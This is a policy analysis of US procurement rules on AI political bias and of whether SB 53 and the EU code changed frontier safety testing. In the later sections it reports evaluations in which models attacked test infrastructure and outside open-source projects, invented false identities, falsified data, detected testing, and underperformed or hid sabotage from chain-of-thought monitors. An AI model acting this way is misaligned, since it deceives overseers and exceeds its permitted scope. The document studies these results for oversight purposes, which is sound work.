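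The word "intentionally" narrows the second principle. A developer breaks the rule by instructing its model to praise one party, but if the model picked up that habit from its training data, the developer can say it was unintentional. The order also lets suppliers meet the transparency part of the principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A supplier could apparently instruct its model to take a political slant and still satisfy that part by publishing the instruction.

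OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The rules cover any language model an agency buys, for any purpose. They do not apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. They also exempt models under a free open-source licence and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

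An agency must request four things from every supplier:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these requires a new test. OMB notes that cards often include scores on standard benchmarks but does not say which scores an agency should expect. A general inbox is enough for the last item.

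An agency that needs more assurance can ask for the results and methods of the supplier's bias evaluations, such as OMB's example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask about red-teaming for bias, the system prompt, the kinds of answer that filters block, and any changes the supplier made to comply with foreign regulation. But a supplier that has never tested for bias has no results to hand over. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal use has the same weakness.

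OMB wants agencies to make these requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the supplier would then pay for removing its model. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### From principles to contract terms

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff, contains a full contract clause that requires much more than OMB did. The contractor must run evaluations "reasonably designed to detect systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. It must check every year that the system still complies, unless the government sets another interval, and keep records of its methods and results. On request, it must describe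 the red-teaming it did before deployment.

If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor has to fix it for free. A contractor that misses the deadline for correcting a material failure can lose payment for the affected work, have functions suspended or lose the contract.

The clause requires contractors to test, which OMB's minimum does not. But it sets no passing score or number of prompts, so contractors still have a lot of discretion. One company might run 40 prompt pairs each year and another 4,000, and both could argue that their evaluations were reasonably designed.

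The department also redefined neutrality. Under its clause, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, so even an unintended slant is a breach. The clause also covers demographic bias, so a contractor may have to check whether its model rates otherwise identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's sex. The current rules on high-impact AI do not expressly require that comparison.

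These terms apply only where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. They do not yet apply to the management contracts under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

Two suppliers published tests of this kind shortly before OMB issued its rules. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with slants ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

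Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would be consistent with bias in 10% of the political answers.

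Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

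| Model | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The test also measured refusal rates, which ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4, and how often models acknowledged the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, more than any other model.

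Claude could be biased when grading its own answers, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows where the two AI graders differed most. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers from Llama 4 even when one of them was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

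The comparison between companies is weaker evidence than the agreement between graders. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and found that such prompts can noticeably change the results. Businesses that build on Claude directly do not have to follow Anthropic's standards on political topics, so a score for the public chatbot may not apply to the version a contractor installs for the government.

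All these models now have successors, so an agency buying today would need new scores. It would also have to decide whose definition of bias to use. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which Republican and Democratic users both perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. A model could score well with AI graders and still seem biased to its users.

### Did the order cause these tests?

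Neither company mentions the order in its post, but the timing suggests a connection. Both posts appeared while OMB was writing its rules, and both companies wanted federal customers. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's announcement with the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

However, Anthropic had reported on political bias for each of its models since February 2025, five months before the order. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid annoying half of their customers. The order may have encouraged them to publish more, but it did not prompt Anthropic to start testing.

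Company tests may also have influenced procurement requirements. Four weeks after Anthropic published its method, OMB named prompt pairs as an example of a bias test, and the Department of Energy then put them into its contract clause. OMB did not credit Anthropic, so this may be a coincidence. But regulators often adopt tests that companies already run, because they are easy to require and known to be feasible.

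### When a true answer is not neutral

Suppose an official asks a model, "Is human activity the main cause of recent global warming?" The scientific evidence strongly supports answering yes, so truth-seeking requires that answer. But some American politicians reject that conclusion, so a plain yes disadvantages their viewpoint, and the Department of Energy's clause forbids that in default answers.

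The order's wording causes less conflict because it only forbids a model from manipulating its answers in favour of a dogma, and reporting evidence is not manipulation. The conflict grows when a purchasing department replaces that rule with a ban on disfavouring any viewpoint.

Paired prompts have the same difficulty. Anthropic's measure is based partly on whether a model gives similarly strong evidence for both sides, but on a settled question an honest model can offer much less evidence for one side. Imagine a test of 150 topics, 15 of which have settled factual answers. A strictly accurate model might score 20% on those 15 and 100% on the rest, for an average of 92%. A model that invents convincing evidence for whichever side the user prefers would score 100%, so an agency that chose by score alone would buy the less truthful model.

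Testers could reduce the problem by checking answers to factual questions against the evidence and using paired prompts only for questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal. Someone would still have to decide which questions are factual. Economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, for instance, so a tester who treats that question as settled is taking a side. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

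### Who checks the supplier

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues that OMB asks for good principles but provides few ways to enforce them. Hickok's main objection is that suppliers evaluate themselves. They can tune a model to do well on a popular benchmark while it still fails in real use, and they can fill the required cards with generalities because OMB set no minimum level of detail.

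Her main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that includes her organisation told OMB that Grok had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points of Holocaust deniers. The government kept expanding its use of the model. Yet Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test. A model can treat Democratic and Republican requests alike and still make false statements about history, so a good result for neutrality is weak evidence of truth-seeking.

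Hickok also calls the treatment of existing contracts "a massive loophole", because agencies only have to add the new terms to them where practicable. OMB said agencies should make the change before extending a contract, but that can be more than a year away. xAI's contract, for example, runs for 18 months from September 2025. Her complaint that reports of bad answers go only to the supplier seems too strong, because OMB separately told agencies to create a process for their own staff to report violations, though it did not require them to publish the reports.

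The government had reasons for asking so little. Trump wrote in the order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private ...". He told OMB to allow for technical limitations, avoid overly prescriptive requirements and, where practicable, not make companies reveal model weights or other sensitive data. OMB added that agencies often buy through resellers who know little about how the developer trained the model.

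These are good reasons not to demand trade secrets, but weaker reasons to rely on the supplier's own scores, since an agency can put a thousand questions to a model without seeing its weights or training data. Under M-25-22, the general purchasing memorandum, agencies that run independent evaluations must already use test data the supplier cannot see, and the same approach would work for testing bias.

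### The dispute over lawful use

OMB requires four documents, including the supplier's acceptable use policy, and in early 2026 one such policy led to a lawsuit. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human decision, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

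The courts have disagreed about what followed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*) considers that distinction central to the case.

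On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, with one dissent, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court does not hear appeals from California, so its ruling did not directly overturn Lin's. But a supplier that insists on its own limits can lose military work well beyond the contract in dispute.

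The case for the Pentagon's position is serious. Officials who answer to Congress and the courts should arguably decide how the military uses a lawful tool, and a model that refuses an order during an operation could lead to deaths. However, a use can be lawful even if the model isn't good enough for the task.

Suppose a model that identifies enemy vehicles in drone footage is wrong one time in 50. A person who checks each result may catch most of the errors. If the model can fire without that check, every error can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. Both uses might be lawful, but autonomous firing needs much stronger evidence of reliability. Nobody has to produce that evidence while the supplier forbids autonomous firing. Once the contract allows it, somebody must run new tests, but a term permitting "all lawful purposes" does not specify who is responsible for them.

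The dispute also changes what testers look for in safeguards. A company that bans a use has a reason to test whether its model refuses and whether users can get around the refusal, while a buyer with a right to every lawful use will test for refusals and treat them as defects. The Unbiased AI rules do not settle which approach applies, because they exempt national security systems. For those systems, OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

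### The general contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, also proposed lawful-use terms for civilian purchases. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that the licence would have applied regardless of the supplier's commercial terms.

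The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, which could have left many refusals in place. Some refusals come from filters around the model, which a supplier can switch off quickly, while others come from training and remain when the filters are off. Engineers could tell them apart by running the same requests with and without the filters. If a supplier had switched off the filters, a system card that reported results with them on would no longer have described the product the government was using, and someone would have needed to repeat the safety tests.

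After objections from industry, GSA published a milder version of its AI clause in June. It limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and to the model's commercially available functions, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected to parts of it, including the Unbiased AI Principles (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

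GSA then issued a final text that took effect on 19 October. It is binding policy for new contracts, but formal rulemaking with another round of comments is still to come. The term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the model is accurate and objective and acknowledges uncertainty. This requirement is close to the truth-seeking principle, but the final text drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

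| Text | The supplier's duty on bias | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-26-04, December 2025 | Provide four kinds of document, and bias test results if the agency asks | The supplier, if it chooses |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | The government may, with its own benchmarks |
| Department of Energy clause, May 2026 | Follow both principles, run bias tests and check compliance every year | The supplier |
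| GSA draft, June 2026 | Ensure that development and monitoring follow both principles | The supplier, through continuous improvement |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | The government may run automated tests |

Agencies must still put both principles into their contracts for language models, because GSA's change did not repeal M-26-04. An agency that relies on the new GSA clause alone may not satisfy the neutrality principle and may need to add terms like the Department of Energy's.

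The final clause partly addresses Hickok's main objection. It lets the government run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend the model at any time, but it doesn't require the government to run any tests. The March draft also didn't define "safety", so one agency could test for malware and another for rude answers.

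Suppliers dislike tests they cannot see. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to use widely available methods, and ACT, in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks when it signs a contract. A supplier that can lose a contract for failing a test needs to know what counts as a failure. GSA could publish the topics, the scoring rules and some sample questions, and keep the remaining questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

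Another term, which may affect daily testing more, requires a supplier to tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes answers noticeably more biased or less truthful, or weakens safety guardrails. If an update cuts the share of malware requests that a model refuses from 98% to 91%, the supplier will know only if it ran the same test before and after. A careful supplier will therefore repeat its tests with every new version.

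The clause's effect on usage limits is less clear. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it overrides any conflicting supplier policy. If an agency's contract expressly covers a use that the supplier's policy bans, the contract may well take precedence. But this is much narrower than a right to every lawful use, because the agency has to name the use when it buys, and the supplier can decline to bid.

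### What a European buyer asks for

The European Union has model contract clauses for AI that public bodies can choose to add to their purchase contracts. The clauses' concept of safety comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require the supplier to show that the system works safely for its intended purpose.

A European agency buying a tool to summarise benefit claims would therefore ask how often the tool leaves out a doctor's letter, and whether it does so more often for some groups of claimants. An American agency following only the Unbiased AI rules could buy the same tool after reading a card that lists its scores on political questions.

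## Whether firms test what the definitions name

A regulator or a buyer can only read the test results that a developer has produced. Laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act might change which tests developers run, but only if four things happen:

1. A law or code names a risk.
2. The developer adds that risk to its safety framework because of the law.
3. The developer tests its models for the risk.
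4. The results affect a decision, such as whether to release the model.

The laws clearly name risks, so only the other three steps are in doubt. OpenAI is the most useful company to examine because it published one framework before these laws' duties applied to it and another to comply with them.

### Manipulation leaves OpenAI's framework and returns

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In a February 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) listed the framework's risk categories as cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Two months later, it removed persuasion from the list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the company would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating influence operations and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected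 to the removal.

In July 2025 the EU's code of practice made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI signed the code, and in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under the code and SB 53. The framework adopts all four of the code's risks, including manipulation.

Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, a list taken directly from California's SB 53. None of the risk categories in OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions those crimes. That framework defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The new document counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The laws therefore did change which risks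 OpenAI names and how large a harm has to be to count.

They changed the testing thresholds much less. The new framework sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks and three for weapons, and in both cases tiers 2 and 3 repeat the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of 2025 almost word for word. Testers still have to find out whether a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, even though the minimum number of deaths that counts has fallen from thousands to 50. Keeping the thresholds is defensible because a novice with a known pathogen might kill 50 people or thousands.

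| Risk | Preparedness Framework, early 2025 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers, two of them nearly unchanged from 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers, two of them nearly unchanged from 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Listed | Research only | Named, but the upper tiers do not mention them |
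| Manipulation | Listed as persuasion | Removed | Named, without tiers |
| Loss of control | Listed as autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; other parts research only | Three tiers, mostly described as exploratory |

The code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI's published framework has none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and writes that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluations beforehand. The published framework is only a summary of the one OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, so the full version could contain more. But OpenAI writes that it currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks. The law seems to have brought manipulation back as a category without producing a test for it.

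OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. An influence campaign needs fake accounts and an audience, and a company can't find out who will supply them by testing a model before release. But it can measure how persuasive the model is. For example, it could ask 1,000 volunteers for their views on a local tax, have half discuss the tax with the model and give the other half a leaflet, then compare how many in each group changed their minds.

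OpenAI writes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, because the necessary information is secret. California's definition still names nuclear weapons, so a developer can be responsible for assessing a risk that it cannot properly test without the government's help.

### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, with the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the models' system cards assigned a tier in any of the four categories or had a section corresponding to them. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness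 Framework. The Midas Project objects that this framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the rules. OpenAI (2026) had described the two documents similarly when it published the newer one in May.

SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework, so the strength of the complaint depends on what OpenAI promised. Forlini says OpenAI committed to assigning tiers to every new model, but under the framework, OpenAI estimates risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". A lawyer could argue that tiers were not yet practicable for loss of control, because OpenAI calls most of those tiers exploratory. That argument is much harder to make for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical"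 under a threshold that matches tier 3. Writing "tier 3" in the system card would have taken a minute, so this omission looks more like carelessness than concealment.

The complaint about loss of control is more serious, because evading human control is among the risks that SB 53's transparency reports cover. OpenAI also promises in its framework to document the results of its risk assessments in these reports, so readers should be able to find its conclusion about loss of control there. The missing manipulation tier matters less in California, because SB 53 does not cover manipulation.

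If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws instead.

### What OpenAI tested without the label

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on loss of control, but it reports many tests on the subject, which check whether the model respects limits, deceives people or evades monitoring.

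In one of them, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. It hid a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test system, which the models were not allowed to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of runs.

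The UK AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, found more cause for concern. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets such as open-source software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500. In some attacks, it invented false identities to win developers' trust. A developer that had run only the test described earlier could have reported a perfect score on loss of control.

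Astra may also have recognised that the targets were simulated, which would make its attacks weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The same doubt applies to its good results. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of its runs that it was probably being tested. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

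These results are relevant to the tiers that OpenAI did not assign. To reach tier 2 of loss of control, a model must match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. A tier would record OpenAI's judgement of whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably". Without it, readers have dozens of results but do not know how much danger OpenAI thinks they indicate.

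According to the card, OpenAI developed the hidden-answer test after its models broke into Hugging Face, and the British institute based its own test on attacks that models had recently made on real software projects. SB 53 and the code had both named loss of control before the breach, but OpenAI based the design of the hidden-answer test on the breach rather than on either definition.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

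The Midas Project had made an earlier complaint in February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's claim that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. OpenAI had apparently not put those safeguards in place.

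OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and relied on substitutes.

The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework supports the Midas Project more than it supports OpenAI. The safeguards listed for a "High" cyber rating include protection against misalignment when the company uses the model widely inside its own business, and the list does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy comes from the adjacent description of the risk, so OpenAI can argue that the safeguards have no purpose when that risk is absent. Another table also helps OpenAI's case a little, because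 it gives a safeguards report on misalignment as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

The dispute shows a problem with laws that enforce a company's own promises. OpenAI ran the test for hacking and published the result, so up to that point the law could be enforced. But what the result required of OpenAI depended on a second ability that nobody could measure well, and OpenAI both wrote that condition and decided whether the model met it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

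### Frameworks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has also separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy is more detailed, but the company does not use it to comply with the law. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, so hers is a critic's account, but the arrangement resembles OpenAI's.

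SB 53 encourages this division because its penalties apply only to promises in the legal framework. OpenAI's position is slightly less clear because it says its two frameworks together describe its practices. A prosecutor might use that statement to argue that both are binding.

In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. His remark suggests that strict frameworks have a drawback similar to the one in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because a company is less willing to look for a bad result when the consequences of finding one are worse.

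Google DeepMind's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations still applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean the public used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

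xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a rare numerical limit: the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. No legal duty to follow the framework existed in California at the time, and the episode is a good argument for creating one. Under SB 53, xAI would at least have had to defend that reading against the text it had published.

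Just before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study notes that low scores may be natural in a young field, but frameworks that score this low contain little for SB 53 to enforce.

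### When a test result changes a decision

Astra shows that a test can have burdensome consequences for a developer. After OpenAI decided that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, it encrypted copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and monitored all its work with tools. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

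The rating that triggered these steps came from the Preparedness Framework, whose "Critical" threshold for hacking predates both SB 53 and the code, so crediting the laws with the result would be a mistake. OpenAI also had its own strong reasons to be careful, since its models had attacked another company two months earlier.

Commercially awkward results have had less effect. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, and OpenAI interpreted its rule as including an autonomy condition after GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold. A legal duty could matter most in cases like these, where a company's interests conflict with its earlier promises. California has not yet publicly enforced SB 53 in such a case.

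### What public benchmarks covered in 2025

Company documents contain only what companies choose to report, so another approach is to look at the tests themselves. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular benchmarks could provide evidence about the code's four risks. It appeared in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, so it describes the situation before those duties could have had much effect.

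The team reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. It chose five of these and one newer benchmark, leaving out tests of pure coding and mathematics. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists, such as autonomy or discriminatory bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the AI model that agreed best with the experts, labelled the full set. The team then decided which capabilities and tendencies were relevant to each risk.

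| Risk in the EU code | Relevant questions | Share of all questions | What most of them tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Factual errors and social bias |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3,396 | 1.7% | Harmful use of abilities and lawbreaking |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawbreaking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Knowledge of ethical theories |

Even the 0.4% figure overstates the coverage of loss of control. Of the 844 questions, 813 concerned misalignment with human values, and most of those came from philosophy exams. A model can pass an ethics exam and still disable its monitoring. None of the 844 tested whether a model could evade oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

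The 88.2% figure for manipulation, by contrast, overstates coverage. The team counted wrong answers to factual questions as relevant to manipulation, which brought in more than 100,000 questions. Only 642 tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. If only those are counted, coverage falls to about 0.3%, so the popular benchmarks neglected all four risks.

Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only public benchmarks. Companies also use red-teaming and confidential evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo, which can test for things a multiple-choice exam can't be expected to reveal, such as whether a model can escape from a server. The team also left out a benchmark listed as SecureBio, although they had found it in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies were not testing for dangerous abilities, but better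 evidence that, in 2025, an outsider could learn almost nothing about the risks named in the code from the scores companies usually advertised.

### What the 2026 dashboard shows

By September 2026, outsiders could learn more from a dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues had built. It uses 1,188 test items, far fewer than Bench-2-CoP examined, but the team picked them because they measure harmful behaviour related to the four risks. The team also ran the items on models, whereas Bench-2-CoP only classified questions.

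Higher scores mean safer answers. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 88 out of 100, and 73 when the dashboard counted only its worst answer to each item. Mistral Small 4 scored 45 and 16 on the same two measures. Seven of the nine companies on the dashboard's main page had their lowest score on manipulation, including Anthropic with 59.8 and OpenAI with 55.4. OpenAI prefers monitoring this risk to testing for it before release. A small academic team has found a way to test part of it.

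The manipulation requests mainly test whether a model agrees to help. One is for a system that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. A model that refuses scores well, however persuasive it might be if someone got around the refusal. The manipulation scores are also the least certain, because a human checker judged that only two thirds of the reworded manipulation requests still tested the original harm, compared with 96% for loss of control.

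Coverage also remains uneven. Two AI judges graded 12,039 answers that had no fixed scoring rule. More than half concerned manipulation, and only 550 concerned loss of control. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the scores as a measure of legal compliance.

Still, the dashboard suggests that the code can affect testing independently of developers' frameworks. The researchers organised their tests around the code's four risks because the EU had named them. A legal definition can therefore shape what independent testers look for even when the companies it binds do little.

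### Who copied whom

A serious alternative explanation is that companies chose these risks first and legislators copied them. If so, a match between laws and tests would not show that the laws changed what companies test.

The dates support this explanation. OpenAI's categories before April 2025 were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The code's categories are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The two lists match almost item for item, and OpenAI's came first. When the EU made companies assess manipulation, it brought back a risk that OpenAI had listed as persuasion and then dropped.

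Gallagher argues that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code all built on voluntary frameworks because legislators needed the industry's cooperation. There was also a principled reason for designing a law to follow what companies do. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices, since they hold much of the expertise, while giving public bodies some power to check their claims.

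However, companies did not work out the categories alone. OpenAI's 2025 framework credits Meta's for some of its criteria and notes a parallel with Anthropic's. Its 2026 framework draws on a proposal by METR. A common source could explain much of the resemblance between the companies' categories and those in the laws, even if neither copied the other.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that builds on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls this part of the plan "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules that the states wrote first. If Congress agreed, federal law would bind companies to categories that they had once listed voluntarily.

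The period between January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and August 2025, when the EU's duties began, can help separate the two explanations. OpenAI revised its framework during this period, when neither set of duties was in force. It kept its thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber risks, made AI self-improvement a separate category and dropped persuasion. OpenAI would probably have tested for biological, chemical and cyber risks without any law. It may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which had already passed, but that makes the removal of persuasion even harder to attribute to legal pressure.

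Firms also run safety tests that no frontier law requires. The Astra system card reports on self-harm, eating disorders, conversations with teenagers, medical answers and factual mistakes. None of these comes near California's threshold of 50 casualties, and none is among the code's four compulsory risks. Customers, lawsuits and bad publicity are more likely reasons for testing them than either set of rules. Anthropic measured political bias before any federal buyer asked it to, and testers looked for sabotage in o1 before SB 53 or the code existed.

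The evidence for the law's influence is narrower but real. In a document written for regulators, OpenAI restored manipulation, which it had removed from its framework and had no evident commercial reason to bring back. The document uses the regulators' own words, including a threshold of 50 deaths and a list of crimes from murder to theft, neither of which OpenAI had used before. So far these are changes in what OpenAI writes. The tests it reports look much as they would if legislators had followed the companies' lead.

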